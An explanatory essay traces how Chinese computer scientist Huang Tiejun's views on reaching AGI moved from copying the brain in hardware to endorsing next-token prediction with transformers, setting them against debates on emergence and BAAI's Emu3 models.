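# Huang Tiejun on ChatGPT, emergence in large models and the path to AGI

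## How did Huang Tiejun expect general intelligence to be built before ChatGPT?

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a computer scientist at Peking University and the chairman, formerly the president, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in November 2018. He received his doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998, worked on video coding and image understanding, and by 2017 was head of Peking University's computer science department. He still chaired BAAI in June 2026, when he gave the interview in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). BAAI began building language models earlier than most Chinese institutes. It announced Wudao 1.0 in January 2021 and, at the end of May, Wudao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

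Huang's hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can, rested on copying the brain. For years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he had argued that engineers should reproduce the brain's structure in hardware, train the copy, and explain how it works afterwards.

### Large models, scaling and emergence

Chinese speakers usually call the kind of system behind ChatGPT a 大模型 ("large model"), meaning a very large neural network that has learned from broad data. A neural network is made of many simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass a number on to other units. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs.

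Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody writes grammar or geography into the model by hand. ChatGPT was also trained on human judgements of its answers.

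Most language models today use the transformer, a network design that relates every token in a sequence to others. Google researchers published it in June 2017. "Scaling" means improving a model by giving it more parameters, training data and computing power.

Huang was already using the word "emergence" (涌现) in 2017. He meant it in the older sense from the study of complex systems, where it refers to abilities that appear without anyone designing them, as when ants build a nest without a shared plan. Language model researchers use it in a newer, narrower sense, for abilities that seem absent in small models and present in large ones.

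### Making before understanding

Huang told a panel in Beijing in May 2017 that in 2014 he had suddenly found that a technical route to AGI existed, though perhaps not the only one (活动家, *2017GAITC唇枪舌战*, 2017, a Chinese transcript of the discussion). *Research on multimedia technology 2015* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) called the method "imitationism" and distinguished it from the established schools of AI. Engineers were to imitate the brain's structure, approximate the brain in their devices, and surpass its intelligence, mainly by letting the machine learn and train rather than by programming it. In a 2017 paper he wrote alone, Huang changed the term to "imitationalism" and called the machine he wanted a neurocomputer.

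Huang opened the 2017 paper by objecting that most approaches to AI start from the premise that one must first understand the principle of intelligence. He allowed that this may be right for specific abilities such as arithmetic, symbolic logic or the Go-playing of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He thought it was wrong for AGI, because understanding how the brain produces intelligence is one of the hardest problems people face, and a project that waits for the answer depends on solving a harder problem than building AGI. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) repeated the objection in *Brain-like Machine*, a survey of the field, and called the usual view backwards.

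On this account, the shortcut is possible because function comes from structure. Nobody can yet describe intelligence in enough detail to build it from a specification, but the brain's network of cells is a physical object of limited complexity that researchers could in principle record. The 2019 survey therefore puts structure first, function second and understanding the brain last. Huang and his co-authors even expected the working machine to speed up neuroscience.

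Huang's favourite precedent was the aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out a full theory of aerodynamics, and he took this as typical of how engineers have worked for thousands of years. The example is fair but slightly overstates his case, because the brothers spent part of 1901 measuring lift and drag in their own wind tunnel and so had data about which features of a wing mattered.

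The aeroplane also supports only half of Huang's argument. It shows that people can make something before they understand it, but not that they should copy nature closely. At the 2017 panel, Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester used the same example to argue against close copying, saying that would-be aviators kept trying to flap their wings and the Wrights succeeded without flapping. Huang conceded that an aeroplane is very powerful even though it copies only part of a bird. But he said it needs a runway and can do one simple thing, while a fly with some hundred thousand neurons can take off anywhere, chase and dodge. He had no objection to building aeroplanes as long as somebody also tried to build the fly.

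By 2019 Huang had a precedent from within AI in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The survey observed that the network's structure is clear and its results are good, but its mechanism remains obscure. Designers had started without a theory to explain the mechanism, and finding one was the next problem to solve. Huang was therefore citing deep learning well before ChatGPT to support the order of work in his method, though where the structure should come from was a separate question.

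### Map the brain, build the devices, train the machine

The first of the three steps in the 2017 paper's engineering plan is to map the brain. Huang put the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons and more than 10¹⁴ connections. These numbers are large but finite, and according to the 2019 survey, no technical barrier to analysing the cells and their connections was insurmountable. Its examples were a project that had imaged a complete fruit fly brain at nanometre scale in three days, and an American programme to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of cortex. A detailed map of the human brain might follow within 20 years. That would be a large step up from the fly, whose brain has roughly a millionth as many neurons.

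The second step is to build devices that behave like neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Here Huang's quarrel with ordinary neural networks becomes quite specific. Their basic unit descends from a model of 1943, in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as an all-or-nothing switch. A biological neuron works in time. Even the simplest version in the 2019 survey, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, needs a differential equation:

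τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the resistance and τ is a constant that sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and the voltage drops back. Both the timing and the number of spikes can therefore carry information. Huang regarded networks of such units, called spiking neural networks, as the proper model for a thinking machine.

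They are expensive to simulate on conventional computers. Huang and colleagues estimated that simulating a whole human brain in real time, with just this simple neuron, would take about 100 machines the size of Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. They saw software simulation as a stopgap and brain-inspired computing, in which the hardware itself is built as a neural network, as the real solution. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and drew 65 milliwatts. At that density, about 400,000 chips would match the brain's number of connections and draw about 25 kilowatts, not counting the wiring between chips. Scale may therefore not be the worst obstacle. TrueNorth uses simple neurons, and nobody knows whether they are enough.

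A silicon copy of the brain could run faster than the brain itself. The survey's example is a Peking University vision chip modeled on the primate retina. Retinal cells average at most tens of spikes a second, while the chip fires up to 40,000.

Training comes third. The neurocomputer described in the 2017 paper has sensors and a body, and it learns by interacting with its surroundings. The survey traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed building a machine like a child's brain and then educating it.

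The survey reports two encouraging cases as evidence that function would follow from copying the brain. In 2009 a team under Henry Markram in Lausanne simulated a small column of rat cortex, with 10,000 neurons and tens of millions of synapses, and saw gamma oscillations, a rhythm previously known only in living networks. Gerald Edelman's "Darwin" machines, which modelled about 50 brain regions with 100,000 neurons, imitated rodents running mazes, and a robot of the same family won all five of its football matches against a conventional AI system from Carnegie Mellon University. The rat column is the closer test of Huang's thesis because it was the more faithful copy, but it produced only a rhythm, which is some way short of an ability. The Darwin machines did have abilities, but these were modest, and the designers had chosen what to model.

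The plan's weak point is the choice of how much detail to copy. According to the survey, brain-like function can be hoped for once the precision of the simulation "reaches a certain range" (in translation), but it gives no range. Anyone copying a brain has to decide whether the chemistry inside a synapse matters, or the exact shape of a dendrite, and it is hard to see how to decide without understanding a good deal about how the brain works. Huang's method may postpone the need for that understanding, but it probably does not remove it.

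The survey also makes the more speculative claim that the hardware might compute things that no Turing machine, the mathematical model of a digital computer, can. Its example is a Turing machine that prints 1 and another that prints 0.1111… without end, which equals 1 in binary. The survey argues that these are different machines producing different strings, and that only a human mind sees that the values coincide in the limit. This argument is weak, because a computer can prove the equality by handling finite symbols, much as a student does. Wolfgang Maass proved that spiking networks can simulate any Turing machine, and noted that they can take arbitrary real numbers as inputs. Any advantage over Turing machines from such inputs would need precision that noise limits in real devices. Huang and his co-authors left the question open, and the case for copying the brain does not depend on it.

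### What he doubted about deep learning, and what he did not

The 2017 paper does not call ordinary neural networks a dead end, but it argues that nobody can say when they would reach human-level intelligence, because they use simplified neurons and people design their structures. Huang saw an advantage in copying the brain faithfully, because the brain already works.

Huang's comments on the May 2017 panel are the best evidence of how far he sympathized with deep learning. The panel discussed whether more deep learning driven by big data would lead to general AI, or whether it would take a different approach. Huang said that big data, deep learning and neural networks were all the right direction in the long run, though that did not mean they were good enough yet. Other panellists were less enthusiastic. Luo thought deep learning could bring a machine to the level of a five-year-old, who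 mostly perceives. Chen Baoquan, then of Shandong University, argued that data-driven deep learning could not handle abstract thought or the passing on of knowledge, and worried that too much talk of strong AI would waste everyone's time.

Shan Shiguang, who was chairing, pressed for a problem that existing deep learning could not solve even with plenty of good data. Huang answered that it was no surprise if today's networks failed at something, and that they needed improving. By that reasoning, no failure could ever count against the general direction. His answer still makes his view clear. He believed the networks were too weak, and their dynamics too poor, to produce anything like a flash of creative thought. He expected the next generation to be more complex and still to need a training method similar to deep learning.

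Huang thought that a learner could manage with small samples only if it already had a rich structure, which must have come from somewhere. He therefore found it misleading to make the common comparison between a child, who learns to recognise an apple from a handful of apples, and a machine that needs thousands. Evolution has shaped the structure of the child's brain, from single cells onwards, and he counted that whole history as training on big data.

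This was an argument for copying the brain, because a copy would include the results of evolution's training without having to repeat it. But if data built the brain's structure, then training a large enough network on enough data might also produce a useful structure, without any map of neurons. Huang did not draw that conclusion in the transcript, and the panel met about three weeks before the transformer paper appeared, so he was not talking about anything like ChatGPT.

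Huang made bolder claims about consciousness than most of the others. He said that it can emerge in machines, that it would differ from human consciousness, and that the two could communicate, as people and animals do. Yan Shuicheng, who ran the AI institute of the security company 360, objected that a person hugged by a robot will think of it as a machine carrying out instructions. Huang replied that our own feelings are also only appearances that nerve impulses produce. His reply answers the suggestion that something mechanical can't have feelings, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which machines have them.

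At the time, Huang used the term AGI for what others call strong AI. He compared it with the general-purpose computer, a single machine that does different jobs depending on the software installed. In 2017 he also expected AGI to be creative and self-aware, so a system could do a great many intellectual tasks and still fall short of what he then called general intelligence.

### The forecasts

As early as 2015, Huang wrote an article about whether people could create a "superbrain", a machine that matches or exceeds the human brain. His forecasts are reported here second-hand, from an English account in Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. According to Logogram, Huang found no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain, either physically or in simulation. He reasoned from exponential trends that by 2025 people would know whether machines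 can surpass humans, and he expected AGI, on analog hardware, around 2045. The 2025 forecast is hard to score because, at least in this account, he did not say what would settle the question, and Logogram does not judge whether the forecast was right.

Huang hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people are, but he conceded that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen", in Logogram's translation. In 2021, he co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI.

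The 2019 survey gave a slightly earlier date. It predicted that within about 20 years, by roughly 2039, engineers could build a machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance. This depended on neuroscientists finishing the detailed maps by then and on the gradual maturing of devices that imitate neurons and synapses.

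## What did he say ChatGPT and emergence showed in 2023 and 2024?

Huang gave his clearest verdict of these two years on 28 April 2024, when he told an electronics industry conference in Ningbo that all the AI built so far was "weak AI", the kind that does particular tasks. He did not call large models AGI, but he said in the same speech that they understand the world and that their invented answers are a sign of creativity.

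The rest of the record consists only of one newspaper interview, a reporter's account of the Ningbo speech, and a few remarks that Logogram quotes or paraphrases in English. His remarks at BAAI's conferences in June 2023 and June 2024, the most likely sources of a fuller view, have not been found. Nor has any comment by him on ChatGPT from the first months of 2023, or any use of the word 涌现 (emergence) about large models in either year.

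### Huang in 2023

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on models beyond GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. He evidently took the new systems seriously, but we can infer little from his signature about what he thought they could do. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in BAAI's annual conference in Beijing from 9 to 11 June, which focused particularly on risk and ethics, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*.

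Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, an article published that month on the technology site TMTPost, wrote that ChatGPT marks the beginning of general AI and "the turning point for strong AI". Lin presented this as a basic consensus in the industry, though it is easy to mistake for Huang's opinion. In the same sentence, "the emergence of ChatGPT" only means that ChatGPT had appeared. Huang later named a turning point himself, but dated it to 2018.

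*Large models to be key infrastructure in future* (Cheng, 2023), published in China Daily on 14 July 2023, quotes Huang as saying that large models would in the long run become infrastructure for the whole of society, "just like water, electricity and coal". He used the comparison with power generation to argue that having a large model would not keep rivals out, because everyone's models would go on improving for decades. He expected no closed monopoly and thought the companies would end up cooperating, with the market as the main driving force and the government doing the overall planning.

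This industry forecast implies that large models would be useful almost everywhere, but a society can depend on a technology that is nowhere near human intelligence. Huang did not mention AGI or emergence in the published interview.

The power plant comparison almost certainly predates ChatGPT by a year or so. Huanqiu's *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地*, an undated article that features Huang, likens large models to a power plant that keeps supplying intelligence, and it treats a Stanford paper of August 2021 as recent news. The article's reasoning is that developers had been training a separate small model for each use, with labelled data and a lot of manual tuning, and often had to start again when the setting changed. One large model could serve many uses, as one power station serves many factories. It is unclear whether Huang or the reporter chose the comparison.

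In *Exclusive Interview With Huang Tiejun* (2024), Huang says that for now bigger is better, but the interview probably took place before 2024. Reeman, a robot vendor, reposted it from Beijing Business Daily. The introduction ties it to a forum in Changsha on 18–20 October of an unstated year, at least six months before the repost. The interview never mentions ChatGPT either, so it is weak evidence of his view of scaling after ChatGPT.

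Huang's strongest known claim about capability in 2023 comes secondhand from Logogram. It reported him as saying that AI was already ahead of people in some narrow ways, because its sensors could be more precise than human sense organs and language models had more general knowledge than any one person. Only the remark about knowledge concerns large models, and it is hard to dispute. Developers were training models on a trillion tokens or more. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 17,000 years to read that much. But a model trained on that much text can still get simple facts wrong.

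### Other readings from the summer of 2023

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University professor who helped found AI research in China, had an example of this. He had asked a version of ChatGPT that was still in the laboratory for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the correct words, asked again several times, and kept getting nonsense.

Zhang Bo made a stronger claim that summer than any on record from Huang. Wenhui Daily's *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023) reports that at the World AI Conference in July he called ChatGPT "a step towards AGI" that already showed "sparks" of it (both phrases in translation). He gave two reasons. ChatGPT's behaviour in conversation resembled a person's, which is the goal behaviourists set for AI. It could also do many tasks in an open range of subjects, whereas earlier systems, whether built from hand-written knowledge or from data, each did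 a single task in a limited field. He considered this second property a major breakthrough.

Zhang Bo and Huang differed more sharply over what to do next. Zhang Bo held that researchers would find the "golden key" to further progress only by thoroughly working out how large models operate internally. Huang had argued since 2017 that engineers should build first and explain later, and ChatGPT gave his view at least some support, since OpenAI had built it without the understanding Zhang Bo wanted. The school song error supports Zhang Bo's view, because a fault like that is hard to fix reliably without knowing its cause.

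Zhang Yaqin, who headed Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), told the Summer Davos meeting in Tianjin on 27 June 2023 that ChatGPT was the first software to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He said generative AI was not yet fully AGI but offered a path to it (AIR's summary of the session, *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心*, 2023). In AIR's undated *大模型及其发展趋势*, he estimated that AGI was perhaps ten years away, or even twenty. He also complained that large models compute far less efficiently than the brain, which runs on 20 watts, and called for new algorithms that activate only part of the network at a time.

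Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, told BAAI's own conference by video on 9 June that AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence", according to the rough live transcript accompanying PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023). He said current systems "don't really reason nor plan" and gave two technical reasons.

One of LeCun's reasons was that a network performs a roughly constant number of computing steps between input and output, however hard the question is. This was a fair description of a model that answers straight away. It applies less well to a model that writes out its working, because every extra token adds another round of computation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and built it to work this way, so this part of LeCun's case is now weaker.

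His other reason concerned errors that pile up. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and suppose the errors are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this within next-token prediction except by making e as small as possible, and that researchers should redesign the system. The formula is right if you grant its assumptions, but they are strong ones. It treats every slip as fatal, and a model that notices a mistake halfway through can go back and correct it.

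LeCun wanted a system that would use a "world model" to predict the consequences of possible actions, then choose a sequence of actions that kept some penalty score low. He admitted that nobody had built the full architecture. He compared it with babies, who learn about gravity by watching before they can talk. A five-month-old is not surprised when a toy car rolls off a platform and seems to hang in the air, but a ten-month-old is. LeCun thought a system trained only on text misses most of what babies learn this way.

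### Scale and hallucination in April 2024

In a speech in Ningbo, Huang drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. He said that people get to know the world through their five senses, while AI gets to know it through the relations of meaning in language, for example by learning which words are close together and which are far apart. He thought this should count as understanding the world. *不能简单地将AI幻觉“一棒子打死”* (Ji, 2024), a report for a Chinese electronics newspaper, mostly paraphrases the speech.

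"Near" and "far" are fairly literal here. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and researchers often measure how close two vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training the model to predict the next token determines these positions. Text indirectly records many facts about the world in this way, which is the best argument for Huang's position, though LeCun's example of babies is the best argument against it.

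Huang then came closest to a theory of emergence. He said that when a neural network reaches a certain scale, its grasp of how concepts are related becomes richer and richer, and it gains the ability to generate content. This describes a threshold, as in the newer sense of emergence, though the word 涌现 does not appear in Ji's report. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since small networks also generate text, though badly. But usable ability can appear quite suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly, as LeCun's formula shows. If e, the chance of an error on each token, is 10 per cent, a 50-token answer is right about 0.5 per cent of the time. If e is 1 per cent, the answer is right about 61 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, about 95 per cent. So if scaling keeps lowering e, a model can go from almost always failing a task to almost always succeeding, even though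 e falls smoothly.

The speech was mainly about hallucination, the usual name for false or invented statements from a generative model. Huang preferred to call it imagination. He said that people who want to create an intelligence stronger than their own should not reduce hallucination, because a model without imagination would be no different from a huge library for looking things up. His underlying reason was that human intelligence is limited, and that surviving in a vast universe will raise problems it cannot solve.

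There is something in this. A language model produces a new poem and a false date by the same process, drawing the next token from a probability distribution. Developers can make the draw more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature, T. If the network gives token i a score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, which makes its output predictable, while raising the temperature makes it pick lower-scoring tokens more often. So one way of controlling a model does reduce the variety of its output.

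A predictable answer can still be false. If the top-scoring token is wrong, turning down the temperature makes the model repeat the error more consistently. Developers can also reduce hallucination by having a model consult documents or by training it to answer "I don't know" when appropriate, and neither method need stop it from writing fiction on request. Zhang Bo's request for the school song had one right answer, so invented lyrics didn't help him, however imaginative they were. Huang's argument works as a warning against heavy-handed control, but it does not show that the rate of factual error should stay where it is.

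### A breakthrough, and still twenty years to go

In Ningbo, Huang sorted AI into four types. Special-purpose AI, or weak AI, completes specific tasks, and he put every existing system in this category. General AI reaches the ordinary human level in all respects, adapts to its surroundings and completes every task on its own. Autonomous AI also adapts to its surroundings, but at the level of an animal. Superhuman AI is better than people in every respect.

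The types in Huang's scheme don't form a simple ranking, since a system can be autonomous without being general, like the fly he had praised in 2017 for dodging and chasing. No type really fits a large model, which is broad but not autonomous. Huang set the bar for general AI at full human level, so anything below it fell into the bottom category, "specific tasks". That is an odd description of a system that will write a contract, a sonnet or a computer program on request, and Zhang Bo had singled out this breadth as the breakthrough.

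Also in 2024, Huang said that in 20 years AIs would perceive the world as humans do, be able to do anything humans can, and run orders of magnitude faster. "What will be left for us to do?" he asked, in Logogram's translation. His 20-year forecast gives a date of 2044, close to the 2045 he had given in 2015.

Huang's definitions help reconcile the long wait for AGI with his praise for large models. A machine is narrowly superhuman if it beats people at one or more abilities, but it is AGI in his sense only if it matches them at every ability. The date of AGI therefore depends on whichever ability comes last, and a leap in language and general knowledge might not bring it closer. Given his emphasis on perception and independent action, those will probably come last. Neither Ji nor Logogram reports Huang reasoning this way, so this is a reconstruction, but it fits what he said in both cases.

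A less flattering explanation is that he may not have recalculated. The 2019 survey had already put its brain-like machine about 20 years away, and five years later, after ChatGPT, he again said 20 years. The two forecasts are not of quite the same thing, but people often pick 20 years as a round number for technology that nobody knows how to build yet. Zhang Yaqin's upper estimate was also 20 years.

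Huang would probably have moved his date for AGI closer if ChatGPT had greatly surprised him about the path to it, and there is no sign that he did. It is less clear how he expected AGI to be reached, because his 2024 forecast, in Logogram's translation, does not mention the analog hardware in his 2015 forecast.

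## Did large models change his mind about copying the brain?

In early 2026 Huang said that people had found the path to general intelligence, which was next-token prediction with a transformer. He still wanted engineers to build first and explain later, as he had in 2017, when he wanted them to build a copy of the brain.

He explained this in an interview with The Intellectual, a Chinese science outlet, shortly after Nature published a paper on BAAI's Emu3 model. His phrases here come from Geopolitechs' English translation, *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. The interview is his fullest account of large models, but it took place nearly two years after the Ningbo speech, so it can't establish what he thought in 2023.

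### The path he thought people had found

Asked for the decisive turning point of recent years, Huang chose 2018, when OpenAI trained the first GPT, rather than the release of ChatGPT four years later. He said that before 2018 people mostly designed machine intelligence by hand and controlled every piece of its logic. Since then, they had trained models on data and let intelligence emerge, which he compared to the evolution of life on Earth. In Jin (2026), *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, a Guangming Daily report of 10 February, Huang also called ChatGPT a major breakthrough for language models, on a route OpenAI had followed since 2018.

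2018 is too sharp a dividing line, because researchers had been training networks on data for decades, and Huang's 2019 survey cited deep learning as an example of something that worked before anyone could explain it. The date was also chosen in hindsight, since the survey came out a year after the first GPT and still proposed to start by mapping the brain.

Huang argued that predicting the next token should lead to intelligence because every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, as an animal does when it decides whether to flee. Evolution improved animals' odds of choosing correctly, and training does the same for a model.

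Two things have to come together for this to work. The transformer supplies the structure, and Huang compared its role to that of DNA. Data supplies the environment, whose pressure gradually shapes what the structure can do. The central operation in a transformer is attention. For each token i the network computes a "query" vector qᵢ, and for each token j a "key" vector kⱼ. It then gives token j the weight

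aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors, and mixes in information from the other tokens in proportion to their weights. A word's vector therefore depends on the text around it, whereas older methods gave each word one fixed vector. Huang's example was the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in which a reader can understand a character only by connecting clues scattered over dozens of chapters.

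He then said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". He argued that large models could pass the Turing test and were more capable than many people, so it was unreasonable to refuse to call them AGI just because nobody understood how they worked.

In April 2024 he had classed every existing system as "weak AI". Models improved a good deal between then and 2026, but he also loosened his definition of general AI. In Ningbo, he required it to match ordinary people in every respect, whereas in 2026 it only had to perform a wide variety of tasks as they do. He also set aside self-awareness, which in 2017 he had expected AGI to have, and said that if the definition required it, AGI either did not exist yet or remained an open question.

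Huang attributed the stricter definition to the people who coined the term in the 1990s. That is doubtful, because Mark Gubrud, the physicist usually credited with first using it, wrote in 1997 that such systems need not be conscious.

### An old argument with a new structure

In 2026 Huang used the example of the aeroplane again to make the same point as in 2017. He said that anyone who waited for a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years. He welcomed understanding but thought it should not be a precondition for building AI.

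He added, "I used to think that way myself, but eventually I liberated myself from it." Large models confirmed this part of his thinking but did not cause it, because he held the view years before ChatGPT. His 2017 paper opened by rejecting the idea that principles must come first, and his group had published the method in 2016. He didn't say when he changed his mind. It was most likely around 2014, when by his own account he suddenly saw that a technical route to AGI existed, though he may also have been simplifying his past for an interviewer.

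Large models seem to have changed his idea of where the structure comes from. In 2017 he used the idea of evolution as training on big data only to argue for copying the brain. By 2026 he had drawn another conclusion from it, that a suitable network with enough data might go through something like evolution itself.

The drawback of this change is that the brain was known to produce general intelligence, while nobody knew whether the transformer could. The case for the transformer rests on its results. Those are strong, but they cover only what transformers have done so far, and transformers may still fall short of AGI.

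The comparison with evolution is also loose. Evolution changes the design of organisms across populations over many generations. In ordinary training, engineers fix the transformer's design in advance, and an algorithm adjusts one network's parameters to reduce its error. People also choose the "environment". In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more so. This supports Huang's emphasis on data, but much of the improvement in data came from people finding better ways to collect and filter it. The study starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it can't measure how much the transformer contributed.

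### Brain research continued

Huang had not abandoned the older programme in 2024. He was sixth of eleven authors on *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a review that the journal received in March, before the Ningbo speech, and accepted in June, after it. Wang and colleagues want artificial neurons to imitate real ones more closely, including the inhibitory neurons that damp down unwanted signals. They also describe language models as relying mainly on probability to predict the next word, without the "mental language" that people share. Huang judged such models much more favourably in Ningbo, claiming that they understand the world.

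The review even ends with the claim that "it is necessary to understand brain intelligence first", which contradicts what Huang had argued since 2017 and would argue again in 2026. The review has eleven authors, so that sentence may not be his own view. It is better evidence of his group's work at the time, as it cites the group's high-speed camera, which imitates the retina, and several of its methods for converting ordinary neural networks into spiking ones.

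Conversion usually means training an ordinary network and then replacing each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing rate approximates the unit's output. The learning happens in the ordinary network, and the spiking version can then run on less power. This is useful, but quite different from the 2017 plan, in which intelligence was supposed to come from the copied brain structure.

Wang and colleagues also write that spiking networks are hard to scale up and perform significantly worse than conventional ones. This may help explain Huang's change of emphasis, although he did not give it as his reason in the interview. By 2026, the successful results had come from conventional networks rather than faithful copies of the brain.

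Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab still carried news of him in May 2025, in *Huang Tiejun* (2025), though the item was about BAAI's mission, not brains. By February 2026, his account treated the brain, once his blueprint, as another source of data for a transformer to learn from. According to Jin, the new approach could interpret brain signals as well as other complex data.

### Does his case need sudden jumps?

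Jin also reports that Huang said people had mastered a way to make different kinds of intelligence emerge (涌现) within one system. The strength of this claim depends on which sense of "emergence" he meant.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined emergence in the narrower sense used in language model research. It said that one cannot predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near chance over a range of sizes and then improved sharply at larger sizes.

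Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring can create the jump. The arithmetic is that of LeCun's formula. If an answer has ten tokens and the marker accepts only a perfect one, a model that gets each token right with probability p has an expected score of p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number right |
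|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 9.5 |

The middle column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, while the right-hand column shows the same models improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, the sharp rise largely disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by deliberately choosing harsh scoring measures.

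This undermines the idea that something abrupt must have happened inside the model. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use a wrong answer, even one with nine correct digits.

A 2025 paper by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggests that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring. They trained the same networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the share that learned it changed gradually with scale. A single series of models could therefore show a sudden jump even though the chance of success rose smoothly.

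Huang's remark in Ningbo that networks gain the ability to generate content at "a certain scale" assumes a threshold, so this research weakens it. But his main argument in 2026 depends only on models having abilities that nobody designed into them. A language model that learned to translate by predicting text has such an ability, whether its scores rose suddenly or slowly.

That claim is safer, but it proves less. Long before the first GPT, image classifiers were learning features that nobody had designed, so emergence in this sense is not unique to the transformer and does not show that the transformer leads to AGI. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who like Huang come from the study of complex systems, set a stricter standard in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that a list of surprising abilities is not enough, and that a claim of emergence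 should identify a simpler, higher-level description of how the system works, as a few variables such as pressure and temperature describe a gas. By that standard, Huang has to give at least part of the explanation when he claims emergence.

### Emu3 and the physical world

Emu3 was BAAI's attempt to extend next-token prediction beyond language. Most image and video generators of the time used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Emu3 instead converts patches of an image or video into discrete tokens from a learned vocabulary and puts them in the same sequence as text. One transformer predicts the next token, and a decoder turns the visual tokens back into pixels.

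BAAI released Emu3 on 21 October 2024, six months after the Ningbo speech. Hua (2024), in *原生多模态世界模型Emu3发布*, reported that its developers had trained the transformer from scratch on text, images and video together. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said the model opened broad prospects for multimodal AGI. The institute was publicly backing this route by late 2024, although the recorded statement is from Wang, not Huang.

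BAAI reported that human judges preferred Emu3's images to SDXL's, that Emu3 had a higher average than LLaVA-1.6 across 12 tests of image understanding, and that it outscored OpenSora 1.2 on VBench, a video benchmark (Zhidongxi, 2024). All three rivals were open models, and SDXL was more than a year old, so the results show that one simple design could compete with specialised systems, but not that it beat the best of them. Huang told The Intellectual that a version of Emu3 also matched specialised robot models on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm follows chains of instructions.

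In *Emu3.5*, BAAI's Emu3.5 Team (2025) wrote that the earlier Emu models had focused mainly on short or small-scale data, which left it unclear how to scale up to long videos. Their successor, Emu3.5, has 34.1 billion parameters and was trained on more than 13 trillion tokens, many of them from 63 million internet videos totaling about 790 years. It learned by next-token prediction, as a language model does, but errors on visual tokens counted half as much as errors on text so that the large number of visual tokens would not dominate training.

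Huang made the strong claim that, as parameters, data and computing power grew, this model began to show "emergent abilities to understand and predict the dynamics of the physical world". The team reports that its error fell steadily on all nine held-out datasets during the first stage of training, including on kinds of task outside the training mix. That is good evidence that more training helped. But the curves follow one model through one run, so they do not show an ability that large models have and small ones lack, and the error fell smoothly, without a jump.

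It is also unclear how much physics the main network learned. In the long-video data, the team kept an average of 0.27 frames a second, or about one every four seconds. A cup falls from a table in roughly 0.4 seconds, so most falls would happen entirely between two frames. To produce continuous video, Emu3.5 generates key frames and passes them to a separate diffusion model, which fills in the motion. The main network may well learn that a cup on the edge of a table in one frame is often in pieces in the next. That is useful knowledge of cause and effect, but it is less detailed than the word "dynamics" suggests.

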